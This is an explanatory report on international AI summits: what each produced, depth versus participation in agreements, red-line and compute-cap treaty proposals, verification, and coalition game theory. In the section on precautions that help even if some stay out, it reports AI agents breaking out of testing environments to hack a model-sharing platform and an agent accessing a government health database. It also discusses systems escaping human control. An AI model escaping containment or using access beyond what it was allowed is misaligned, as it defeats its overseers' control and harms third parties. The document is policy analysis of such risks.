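# Modest commitments or ambitious agreements: choosing what an international AI summit should aim for

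## What AI summits are and what they can produce

The AI summits are a series of international meetings where governments, AI companies and researchers discuss the risks and uses of artificial intelligence and the rules it may need. The first took place in November 2023 at Bletchley Park, north of London, and later ones in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Geneva will host in June 2027 and the United Arab Emirates in 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Geneva to host 2027 global AI summit* (2026). So far the meetings have produced declarations, a scientific report, a network of government testing bodies and some promises from companies, but no binding agreement, meaning a treaty or other instrument that creates legal duties for those who join.

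Each host has to choose between seeking a modest commitment and seeking an ambitious agreement. A modest commitment is a promise narrow or weak enough that the parties will accept it now, and it is usually voluntary. An ambitious agreement would require large changes in behaviour and would usually be legally binding, with checks on compliance. A summit lasts a few days and happens about once a year, so time and political attention spent on one aim are not available for the other.

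### Who comes, and what they have signed

The host sends the invitations and sets the agenda. Presidents and prime ministers usually meet in one session and ministers in another; in Seoul, the two groups met on successive days and issued separate texts. Company executives, academics, campaigners and international organisations also attend. Some meetings are smaller. At Bletchley, the leaders of ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, to discuss the testing of new models (UK government, *Safety Testing*, 2023).

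The summits' guest list has grown and their subject has widened. Bletchley was the "AI Safety Summit" and focused mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Paris was the "AI Action Summit" and New Delhi the "AI Impact Summit". Shortly before Paris, Velasco, Martinet and colleagues (2025) wrote a memo, *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, with help from organisers of the earlier meetings. They noted that the French hosts had added tracks on work and culture, and warned that a wider agenda could entangle the series in broader disputes, such as the one over social media.

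Counts of endorsers depend on the date, because governments can add their names later. For Paris, ThePrint reported 58 countries plus the EU and the African Union, while HRD's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI* reported 64 signatories. The New Delhi total rose from 88 on 21 February 2026 to 91 three days later, after Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala joined, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). Both New Delhi totals include two organisations, the EU and a UN agency for agricultural development.

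| Date | Host | Endorsers | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 November 2023 | United Kingdom (Bletchley Park) | 28 countries and the EU; New Zealand joined in October 2024 | Bletchley Declaration on the risks of frontier AI |
| 21–22 May 2024 | South Korea, with the UK as co-chair (Seoul) | Leaders' text: 10 countries and the EU. Ministers' text: 27 countries and the EU | Safety promises from 16 companies; plan for a network of testing institutes |
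| 10–11 February 2025 | France, with India as co-chair (Paris) | 60 in one early count, 64 in another | Statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI |
| 16–20 February 2026 | India (New Delhi) | 88 on 21 February 2026; 91 on 24 February 2026 | New Delhi Declaration; company promises on usage data and on testing in more languages |
| 21–22 June 2027 | Switzerland (Geneva) | – | Still to come |

### How a summit text comes about

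The series has no permanent secretariat, so each host assembles a team and starts largely from scratch. For Geneva, the Swiss cabinet has appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to steer the preparations. The Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026) describes months of preliminary events open to governments, businesses, researchers and civil society. The Swiss government puts the cost of the main event at about 6 million francs and has ruled out letting sponsors influence the agenda or the political results.

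Talks between officials then take up most of the time. Before the Paris summit, a working group of 29 states, 6 international organisations, 7 technology companies and 10 civil society organisations met for seven months to find points of consensus on how to govern AI. In *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance*, its co-chairs, Singh and Verdier, reported agreement on a list of topics and on general principles such as transparency and accountability. They called the exchanges on how to make different countries' standards and policies work together important but "inconclusive". They also reported that the group had understood from the outset that "governance" could mean codes of conduct or shared good practice instead of regulation.

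Each government also has to clear the text at home, and the EU's documents for the New Delhi summit illustrate the timetable. In mid-January 2026 the European Commission notified member states that it meant to enter discussions on a declaration, under a procedure for non-binding instruments. On 10 February delegations received a revised draft, the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), which left the number of countries blank and listed the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". The formal step towards endorsement followed two days later, and on 20 February the European Commission's *European Union endorses Leaders' Declaration at AI Summit in India* (2026) announced that a vice-president of the Commission would endorse the declaration for the Union. The final version, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), is almost word for word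 the draft of 10 February, with some spelling and grammar corrected. India released it late on 21 February, a day after most people expected it. The host seems to have been waiting for the list of endorsers, since the wording had been ready for well over a week.

Summit declarations accumulate qualifiers because governments can't be outvoted. If a government objects to a phrase, the host can drop the phrase, soften it or go without that government's endorsement, and softening is usually the easiest. At Bletchley, the countries resolved to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks, and "as appropriate" lets each of them judge when action is due. The New Delhi text uses the word "voluntary" ten times. In six places the endorsers "take note of" an initiative, a diplomatic formula for acknowledging that it exists without taking on any duty towards it.

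A government that still dislikes the text can attend the summit without signing. Participants in Paris came from over 100 countries, according to Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025), but only about 60 states and organisations signed, and the United States and Britain were among those that did not. China took part in Seoul in person, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* (2024), but is not listed in the ministers' statement. If some governments refuse to sign, the host can seek a stronger text with a smaller group, or publish a summary in its own name as chair, as Britain did at Bletchley alongside the agreed declaration. Other participants don't have to agree to a chair's summary, so it doesn't commit them to anything.

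### What the different outcomes oblige anyone to do

The least demanding outcome is a declaration of principles. In the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China, accepted that frontier models have the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate on the problem. The declaration creates no legal duties, and its only dated item is a closing remark that the countries look forward to meeting again in 2024.

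A work programme or a joint scientific report requires work as well as agreement. At Bletchley, governments commissioned the International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI, a survey of the evidence, and an interim edition was out by the Seoul summit. Ministers at Seoul resolved to work together on further reports. Such reports need authors and government support, but no government has to act on their findings. The ministers also planned to work with companies and academics to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe, "with the ambition of" having proposals ready before the Paris summit (*The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit*, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2024). Because this was only an ambition, a government that brought no proposals to Paris would not have broken a promise.

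A summit can also produce a network of AI safety institutes, which are public bodies that test AI models and develop better ways to test them. In Seoul, the leaders of ten countries and the EU declared a "shared ambition" to link such institutes internationally so that they could exchange information about models, monitor accidents and develop common tests. A network requires more from governments than a declaration does, because they have to pay for staff and the staff have to share what they learn. But the leaders said only that their cooperation "may include" these activities, and their text doesn't let institutes demand models from the companies that built them.

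Voluntary company commitments can be much more demanding. In Seoul, sixteen companies, including Google, OpenAI and China's Zhipu.ai, made the promises collected in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024); the Montreal AI Ethics Institute later put the number at twenty. Each company was to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit, with its own rules for testing its models and for responding if they proved dangerous. The framework had to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable and explain how the company would stay below them. If no precaution could keep the risk below those thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

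Read literally, that last clause is a promise to stop, but several things weaken it. Each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input "as appropriate", and judges for itself whether a model has crossed them. It may later change its approach if it explains the change publicly, and none of this is legally binding. The commitments do specify a product and a deadline, so an outsider could check in February 2025 whether a given company had published a framework. The Bletchley Declaration contains nothing that anyone could check in that way.

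A binding agreement is at the top of the scale, but the example has to come from outside AI. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, states committed to phasing out the production and import of substances that destroy the ozone layer. A state that joins but does not phase them out breaches international law, and to comply it has to impose rules on its own industry. Velasco and colleagues attribute part of the protocol's success to its clearly defined scope.

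### Depth, participation and two effects

The legal form of an agreement is a poor guide to how much it changes. States could sign a treaty that obliges them to do what they were already doing, and a company could give up a profitable product because of a promise that no court would enforce. The useful measure here is depth, which is how far an agreement makes its parties act differently from how they would have acted without it. Nobody observes what they would have done otherwise, and it may differ from what they did before the agreement. The Seoul promise to publish a safety framework had no depth for a company that was going to publish one anyway, even if the framework is excellent.

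The other measure is participation, meaning how many of the states or companies that matter to the problem have joined. *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the United States and China together control roughly 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. For an agreement on frontier models, their participation therefore counts for more than that of most of the other 89 on the list.

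A small agreement can also make a later, stricter one more likely (a momentum effect). But it can instead take the place of a stricter agreement, or make one less likely (a substitution effect).

In a block of ten flats, music keeps people awake. Some residents want a rule against music after ten at night, with a fine. Others think the rule will never pass and suggest that everyone sign a notice in the hall promising to be considerate. Suppose nine flats sign and the drummer on the third floor does not. Participation is 90% by number of flats but close to zero by share of noise, since the drummer makes almost all of it. Depth is also low if the nine were already quiet. The signing could lead to either of two outcomes the following year, and nobody can tell which on the night. The residents, having met and found that they mostly agree, may pass the rule (momentum). Or somebody may propose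 the rule and be told that the building already has a notice about that (substitution).

### The two positions

Many people who welcome small commitments from AI summits want binding ones eventually, as their critics do. The disagreement is more about which of the two effects is stronger and how much time there is.

Those who favour modest commitments argue that a declaration, though it makes no one safe by itself, is what governments will accept at present and builds things a later agreement would need, such as shared evidence and officials who know one another. A week after Bletchley, Cuéllar (2023), in *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, conceded that Britain had not come close to solving every policy problem in AI, but still judged the meeting "a major diplomatic breakthrough" that put the world on a path to lower risk. Velasco and colleagues argue that because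 another summit was always coming, governments in Seoul could get companies to promise results for Paris, and that these promises gave safety teams inside those companies more influence. Those who favour modest commitments also think that a host who insists on binding terms now will probably end up with nothing. In New Delhi the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, rejected centralised oversight of AI outright. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who wants binding international agreements, nonetheless told Nolan that it was "a good sign" that New Delhi had produced any commitments at all.

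People who favour ambitious agreements start from the size of the possible harm and ask what would reduce it. They argue that a voluntary promise is weakest when keeping it becomes expensive, which is when it would be needed. A text that every government can sign probably requires little of the governments and companies that create most of the risk. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on dangers from AI, told Nolan that people in the corridors at New Delhi had discussed risks from child safety to loss of control "with greater urgency than ever", and that none of this reached the official outcome. At the time of Seoul, Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) included a call for governments to agree on red lines, AI behaviours or uses that an agreement would forbid outright. People who take this view may accept small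 steps, but they object that leaders can leave a summit with a signed text and the credit for having dealt with AI, and then feel less pressure to take harder steps.

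## Working out how much agreement a risk requires

Before deciding how ambitious to be, a summit host has to work out what would happen if only some of the relevant parties joined. Some AI risks shrink a little each time another government or company takes precautions, while others remain almost as large until everyone who could cause the harm has agreed to hold back.

### Precautions that help even if some stay out

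When a company reports that one of its models has misbehaved, anyone can look for the same fault elsewhere, including companies that never report anything themselves. In one such incident in July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). In another, which Australia's prime minister disclosed in September, an OpenAI agent accessed a government database of health statistics. UN Secretary-General António Guterres has since argued that openness about serious incidents and near misses would help countries learn from one another, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026).

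Testing works in much the same way. A company that finds a dangerous fault in its model and fixes it before release removes one source of accidents, whatever its competitors do.

An invented example shows how much partial agreement can help here. Eight developers each have a 2% chance per year of a serious accident, independently of the others. The chance of at least one accident in a year is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 14.9%. If a testing regime halves the risk of every developer that adopts it, that chance falls to 9.6% with six adopters and 7.7% with all eight. Adoption by six developers therefore provides about three quarters of the reduction from adoption by all eight (5.3 percentage points out of 7.2).

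Each year spent waiting for the last two forgoes those 5.3 points, and it would take almost three years at 7.7% instead of 9.6% to make up for one year of delay. That holds even if settling for six meant the other two never joined.

The result depends on the holdouts being no riskier than the companies that join, but careful companies are probably the easiest to sign up. In the right-hand column below, the six companies that join were already running only a 1% risk, and the two that refuse run a 5% risk.

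| Who adopts the testing regime | Chance of an accident if all eight start at 2% | Chance if six start at 1% and the two holdouts at 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 14.9% | 15.0% |
| Six | 9.6% | 12.4% |
| All eight | 7.7% | 7.8% |

The total risk at the start is almost the same, but the six now deliver only a little over a third of the possible benefit. Their signatures are still worth having, but a host with limited time should spend most of it on the other two.

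Preventing the theft of AI models takes wider agreement than it first appears. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) noted in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, a review of proposals for AI treaties, that attackers who obtain a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could remove its safety features. If several companies hold similar models, a thief needs only one of them to be careless, so good security at six companies out of eight would provide much less than three quarters of the protection that good security at all eight would.

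### Methods that are worth more when others use them too

Suppose a developer wants to sell a model in eight countries, each with its own safety test. If six accept a common test, the developer has to pass three tests instead of eight, or only one if all eight accept it. Governments also gain, because they can compare results and rely on one another's work. This gives the two countries that stayed out their own reason to switch, without anyone having to threaten them.

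Countries need this kind of matching because they may have to rely on each other's tests. Some tests require access to a model's inner workings and staff with security clearance, so a government institute may be able to run them only on models developed in its own country. Institutes elsewhere would have to accept its findings, which is difficult if they use different methods. Scholefield and colleagues point out that merely rewording a test's prompts can change the results significantly. They also cite the British and American institutes' joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a sign that such cooperation is feasible. The two institutes did not need a treaty to run these tests. In November 2026 Guterres asked the UN Security Council for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI*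 (2026).

A voluntary commitment can be enough for a shared test of AI models, since a country that abandons the test mostly inconveniences itself. Agreeing on the test in the first place is difficult because each government would like the others to adopt its own. They might also settle on one that is too easy to pass. A shared test only provides information, so a government that learns from it that a model is dangerous still has to decide whether to act.

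### Restraint that one outsider can defeat

The danger in the invented example could instead be that all eight developers are on course to build a system that nobody could control, and that everyone would be at risk once any of them had built it. The fastest would get there in two years, and each of the others six months after the one before.

Six of the eight developers agree to stop. If the two outsiders are the slowest, the faster of them will build the system in five years, so the agreement delays it by three years. If the outsiders include the developer in second place but not the leader, the delay is six months. If they include the leader, there is no delay. The date depends entirely on the fastest developer outside the agreement. The number of signatures matters very little until all eight have signed, which prevents the disaster altogether.

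Once the others stop, the outsiders might also slow down for lack of published research to copy, or speed up by hiring the people their rivals no longer need.

Estimates of the delay are rough. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the paper expects that the next closest developer would catch up in a couple of years. These figures are from November 2025 and measure the time needed to catch up with the leaders, who may have been some way from a dangerous system.

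A two-year delay can still be valuable if researchers spend it learning how to control such a system, or governments spend it recruiting the holdouts. Otherwise, it only postpones the disaster.

Much of the disagreement between supporters of modest commitments and supporters of ambitious agreements is about which of these examples AI resembles. Someone who expects AI accidents to be serious but limited, like industrial ones, can reasonably accept the six signatures, but someone who expects a single system to escape human control permanently can't be satisfied with them. A person can also hold both views about different dangers. It then makes sense to seek incident reporting from whoever will agree to it, while regarding a limit on dangerous systems as unfinished until it covers everyone.

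### What the ambitious proposals would forbid

The broadest campaign for binding limits is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched at the UN in September 2025. It urged governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

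The organisers list possible red lines without endorsing any of them. Some concern uses of AI, such as giving it authority to launch nuclear weapons or deploying chatbots that pretend to be human. Others concern what a system can do, such as copying or significantly improving itself without explicit human authorisation. These red lines require different levels of international participation. A country that bans chatbots from posing as people protects its own citizens whatever other countries do, whereas a ban on self-replicating systems fails if one developer anywhere builds one.

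The call names no countries whose participation is essential, and a "coalition of the willing" could begin the work. For enforcement, the organisers suggest a treaty, national regulators that can license advanced systems and punish violations, and an international body to check compliance, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Their timetable is less demanding than the headline target. They hoped that by the end of 2026 either a UN resolution would invite negotiations or willing ministers would launch them with a statement. A treaty would come later.

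By early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the call asks for. The organisers had hoped that the New Delhi summit would endorse some initial red lines, but it produced a declaration of voluntary measures. The idea has gained support within the UN. In September its human rights chief, Volker Türk, backed red lines along with independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). Guterres was still asking in late November for a global framework on AI risks within a year. Talks on autonomous weapons, which the organisers list as an example of a red line, ended on 21 November with a softened agreement to keep talking for two more years, according to Associated Press' *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026). These talks suggest that states can find it hard to agree on even one red line,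 though the campaign describes red lines as their "lowest common denominator".

The draft by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, is much stricter. It would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers could build it safely, which might take decades. Since nobody can measure in advance how intelligent a model will be, the draft limits the computation used to train it, counted in arithmetic operations (FLOP). Anyone could train a model freely below 10²² FLOP. Training between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would require approval and monitoring, and training above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal.

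That ceiling is low. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts the training of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or twenty times the limit. People could keep using existing models but could not legally train new ones on the same scale. The draft also restricts research into better training methods and more efficient chips.

The United States and China would have to join first, followed by other states, and would together run the agreement's executive council. To check compliance, members would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 processors (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into monitored facilities. Inspectors would visit those facilities and track new chips from the factory. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that on-site American and Chinese inspectors would have to approve training runs in the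 monitored range. If a country tried to build superintelligence anyway, members could use sanctions and, as a last resort, cyber or military attacks on the facilities involved.

An earlier proposal of this kind, Miotti and Wasil's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposed a global moratorium on dangerous AI development with a threshold of 10²¹ FLOP. Other campaigners would start regulating at 10²⁵ FLOP, ten thousand times higher, so even people who want a treaty disagree widely about where to set the threshold. Scher and colleagues republished their draft in conference proceedings in July 2026, still acknowledging that the political will for it did not exist. There is no public sign that any government has adopted it as a basis for negotiation.

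A conditional treaty would let development continue until tests gave a reason to stop. The idea comes from "if-then commitments", which take effect if a model shows a specified dangerous capability. The computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others recommended such commitments, and Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* turned them into a plan for a treaty that would include at least the United States and China. Two of the Observatory's researchers worked out the provisions with Martin in the 2025 review.

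Under that version, AI safety institutes would set a computation threshold and examine every model above it during development, with access to the model's inner workings. If they judged the risk unacceptable, member governments would have to make the developer pause. Accredited auditors would check each company's security and safety procedures, and cloud providers would report how much computing power their customers use. Scholefield and colleagues' rules would cover military as well as civilian models and, unlike those in some other proposals, would not exempt an international laboratory. No government is known to sponsor this proposed treaty either. The institutes it relies on exist, but the Seoul leaders' text did not give them these powers.

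### Objections and replies

Critics doubt that anyone could verify such agreements, because software is easy to copy and hide. Proponents reply that chips are harder to copy and hide. Belfield counted between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each type of nuclear-related equipment under international export controls, while many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies. Chips already sold are harder to track. MIRI's researchers would look for them using sales records, electricity data, informants and intelligence services, because neither the United States nor China would believe the other's voluntary declaration. Tamper-resistant monitoring devices inside the chips would help, but Scholefield and colleagues rank these as the least ready of the available methods, behind inspections, satellite observation and customs data.

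Knowing where every chip is would not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better methods cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today would take less than 10²² in a little over four years, and anyone could train it without supervision. This is why the draft restricts research, which its authors admit is "normally a bad idea". They argue that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews and protection for whistleblowers could reveal most violations. That seems optimistic, because a few people with a good idea are much harder to find than a data centre, and a list of human experts will help less as AI systems become able to do more of this research.

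The conditional treaty relies less on research controls and more on tests, but Scholefield and colleagues quote the British institute's view that tests cannot certify a system as safe. They also describe an argument by the researcher Luca Righetti that a model which does badly on a test of dangerous knowledge is probably harmless, but one that does well is not necessarily dangerous. It might answer biology questions correctly and still be useless to someone trying to make a weapon. A government whose leading company faced a pause would raise this point. In response, Scholefield and colleagues propose letting institutes require developers to show that the risk is acceptably low, as operators in other dangerous industries must. MIRI's researchers consider it too risky to wait for a warning, because nobody can reliably predict when a dangerous ability will appear, and a model that already has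 one is much harder to control than one that nobody has trained.

Inspectors may catch secret cheating, but they can't stop a government from openly abandoning the agreement. Members of MIRI's agreement could leave with twelve months' notice, and a country that kept its chips might need little time to resume AI development. Scher and colleagues considered destroying the chips and the factories, which could extend that time to a decade or more, but decided against it to preserve the safe uses of AI and keep the proposal politically viable. They rely instead on sanctions and the threat of force to deter defectors. Force would be most credible against small countries. Using it against the United States or China would mean a conflict between nuclear powers, and either country could apparently veto a finding against itself because the executive council works by unanimity. In practice, the agreement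 would therefore depend on both governments continuing to fear superintelligence more than they fear each other.

Belfield would rely more on rewards. In Belfield's scheme, an international agency would certify each country's rules for frontier models, and countries without a certificate could not import the most advanced chips. That gives most governments a strong reason to join. The incentive is weaker for any country that can make the chips itself, and it would weaken for every country if developers learned to build powerful models with less hardware.

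Many governments and researchers don't accept that the danger is large enough to justify an ambitious agreement. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of the AI researchers who responded saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The rest put the chance lower. Supporters of an agreement reply that even 10% is intolerable, since societies guard against risks hundreds of times smaller. American regulators, for example, aim to keep the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 per year. The comparison is fair if the 10% is roughly right, but that figure rests on opinion rather than the engineering analysis behind the reactor figure, so a government that thinks the true number is tiny has no calculation to refute. The red lines campaign partly avoids this dispute by warning in its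 call of losing "meaningful human control" without mentioning extinction.

Scher and colleagues concede that a halt would mean forgoing useful abilities, hurting industry and financial markets, and giving up the American lead. They would exempt specialised systems such as self-driving cars and medical diagnosis. The main loss would be the benefits of better general-purpose models, and it would grow with every year of the halt. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but they want the option of continuing for decades in case the problem proves hard.

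Some critics argue that using advanced AI to do the safety research would be quicker, and that a long ban on training would deprive researchers of their best tool. MIRI's researchers answer that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and later ones too dangerous to trust with it. The disagreement depends on whether there is a stage in between, when models are capable enough to help but still weak enough to control. If there is, a short pause at that point would be better than a long one now. Nobody has shown convincingly whether such a stage exists.

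The draft acknowledges that monitoring chips and researchers would give governments powers they could abuse. It argues that the alternative is worse, because without an agreement perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling the most powerful technology in existence. It proposes limiting the new powers by defining them narrowly, making them transparent and sharing control among several countries.

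The most immediate obstacle is that the necessary governments don't want such an agreement. At a Security Council meeting on frontier AI in September 2026, Kratsios repeated the White House's objection from New Delhi and warned that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. MIRI replies that political will is often absent until a crisis or a change in public opinion suddenly creates it, and that a draft should be ready when that happens. It expects governments to move toward the full agreement in stages. Washington and Beijing would first jointly promise not to use AI for purposes such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and would share limited information. Later they would notify each other of major training runs, and they would negotiate limits only after that. The narrow deal on AI incidents that the two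 countries reached in 2026 is about as far as they have come.

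## Choosing between strict terms for a few and weak terms for many

If some governments refuse to sign a strict text, a summit host can go ahead without them or weaken the text until they accept it. Scholars of international cooperation have studied this choice for decades, mostly in treaties on the environment, trade and arms. They disagree about how often a host has to choose.

### How consensus weakens a text

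Suppose five governments are negotiating a text that all five must accept. Four would accept a duty to report serious AI incidents within a week. The fifth would accept only a promise to "consider" reporting them. If the four prefer a weak promise to none, all five end up with the fifth government's version. The political scientist Arild Underdal described this pattern in 1980, and it became known as the "law of the least ambitious program".

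According to Hovi and Sprinz in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, the law rests on three assumptions: decisions need unanimity or consensus, governments choose by the consequences they expect, and each government cares only about its own gains. The first assumption is usually realistic. In a database of environmental regimes, governments decided by unanimity or consensus in 79% of cases, although the treaties formally required it in only 47%.

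Underdal later narrowed the law to parties whose consent is essential. The United States and China can therefore demand much more in a text on frontier models than a country with no AI industry can.

Negotiators have sometimes overcome a reluctant party's resistance. In the 1980s Britain was the least willing government in European talks on pollution from large combustion plants. The other governments compensated Britain's allies, which left Britain isolated, and it gave way even though it had a veto. Talks on catalytic converters for small cars stalled until the Europeans switched from unanimity to majority voting. Hovi and Sprinz also point out that a veto can protect a strict rule once it exists. After the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on Iraq in 1990, any permanent member could stop the others from lifting them.

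The host of an AI summit can still try to compensate or isolate reluctant countries, even though nobody votes and nothing is binding. But Britain was negotiating inside a community it wanted to belong to, and the United States has much less to fear from being alone at a summit.

### Why high compliance can mislead

States mostly keep the agreements they sign, which seems to favour voluntary texts. In the 1990s, scholars including Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes found that states generally complied and that punishment had little to do with it. They blamed most lapses on unclear wording, governments without the means to comply, and social or economic changes that nobody could control. They recommended technical help, better ways to settle disputes, and openness about what each state was doing.

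In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (1996), Downs, Rocke and Barsoom accepted most of these findings but doubted the conclusion. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed her district's orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her district and fifteen in one that made no cuts, and hears few mistakes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are a waste of money, without considering that her own orchestras may have switched to easier music.

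States choose which treaties to join, and they rarely spend years negotiating one they expect to be broken. High compliance could therefore mean either that states keep difficult promises without enforcement or that they only make easy ones. To distinguish between these explanations, Downs and colleagues looked at how deep each treaty was.

They argued that deeper agreements need stronger enforcement, using the example of two countries that each charge a 100% tariff and agree to cut it. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the agreement. If the cut is 5%, each country can deter the other from cheating by threatening to suspend the agreement for two periods. Even a threat to suspend it forever can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%. The exact figures depend on assumptions that include a 5% interest rate.

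Several treaties fit this pattern. The first American–Soviet agreement on nuclear missiles, in 1972, froze the number of intercontinental launchers when the United States was building none. Its successor, SALT II, allowed the number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Neither agreement needed much enforcement because neither required the two countries to change much. In the 1990s, governments deepened their trade commitments and strengthened enforcement at the same time. Under the old system, a country that lost a case could veto the ruling, but the new World Trade Organization adopted rulings and authorised retaliation unless every member objected.

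Strict treaties without enforcement have often fared badly. After the First World War, the great powers negotiated a naval treaty in Washington that limited converted aircraft carriers to 33,000 tons, but two American ones came closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules systematically and often in secret.

The history of oil tankers is the most useful of these cases for AI. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, and actual discharges ran at three to thirty times the limit. New rules then required separate tanks for ballast water. Almost all owners complied, despite the expense, because a port could detain a ship that lacked the required certificate, which would cost the owner about $20,000 a day. Missing tanks are also much easier to spot than a discharge at sea, so the case doesn't separate the effect of the penalty from the effect of easier detection.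 A rule that companies must test their models carefully resembles the discharge limit, while a ban on selling models without a certificate is closer to the tank requirement.

Downs and colleagues acknowledged some exceptions. The treaties that ended the Cold War arms race were deep and had little enforcement, and one of them cut strategic warheads by 40%. But the Soviet Union was collapsing at the time, and nobody knows how many of those weapons would have been eliminated without the treaty. Downs and colleagues also conceded that changes in technology, prices and ideas had done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. A government that came to see advanced AI as a danger to itself might therefore need little policing.

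They suggested that keeping out states likely to cheat might allow the rest to make deeper commitments. They said they did not know whether governments must sometimes choose between solving a problem and including everyone.

### An example with ten states

There is no world government to make states join a treaty or stay in it, so economists look for "self-enforcing" agreements, in which each member is better off staying in, given how the others would react if it left. Barrett (1994) found in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* that when many countries share a resource, such agreements can achieve little more than the countries would without cooperating.

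Ten identical states are considering a strict safety measure. Each adoption costs the adopting state 6.5 and gives all ten states a benefit of 2, including those that do nothing. No state would adopt the measure alone, since the cost would exceed its benefit. If three states adopted it, each would receive 6, which is still less than the cost. If four did, each would receive 8, for a net gain of 1.5.

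A group of four is stable because if one member left, the other three would lose money and give up too, so the one that left would get nothing instead of 1.5. A fifth member would do better to leave. It would gain 3.5 inside the group (10 minus 6.5), but outside it would get 8 for free from the other four.

The states could instead agree on a weak measure that costs 0.5 and gives every state 0.6. All ten would adopt it.

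| | Strict measure, four adopt | Strict measure, all ten adopt | Weak measure, all ten adopt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit to every state | 8 | 20 | 6 |
| Cost to each adopter | 6.5 | 6.5 | 0.5 |
| Net gain of each adopter | 1.5 | 13.5 | 5.5 |
| Net gain of each outsider | 8 | – | – |
| Total gain | 54 | 135 | 55 |
| Gain due to the agreement | 54 | 135 | 0 |

The best outcome, a total of 135, is out of reach because a state that left a group of ten would get 18 instead of 13.5 if the others carried on. The states can reach either a weak agreement among all ten, with a total of 55, or a strict agreement among four, with a total of 54. The weak agreement adds nothing, however, because a state gains 0.1 by adopting the weak measure even if no other state does, so all ten would have adopted it anyway. If the two measures can operate side by side, the total is 55 with no agreement and 109 with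 a strict agreement among four.

The four members do much worse than the six outsiders, who gain 8 each. Every state would therefore rather be an outsider, which could stop the group from forming.

### Terms in between

Real negotiators can also choose something between the two measures. *Modesty may pay!* (Finus and Maus) shows that modest targets can attract enough extra members to make a treaty more successful overall, though it still falls short of the ideal. *On International Cooperation* (Harstad, 2024) gives a simple version in which each state chooses how much effort to make, and the cost rises with the square of the effort. Members set their targets by weighting one another's interests by w. If w is 1, they choose what is best for the group, and lower values mean more modest terms. A group holds together if it has no more than 1 + 2/w members.

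The most ambitious group, with w at one, therefore has three members. A group with w at one half can have five, and one with w at one quarter can have nine. Each member's effort is proportional to w multiplied by the number of other members. This product is 2 in all three cases, because members who give each partner less weight have more partners to consider. The most modest agreement therefore produces three times as much total effort as the most ambitious one, and no member does less.

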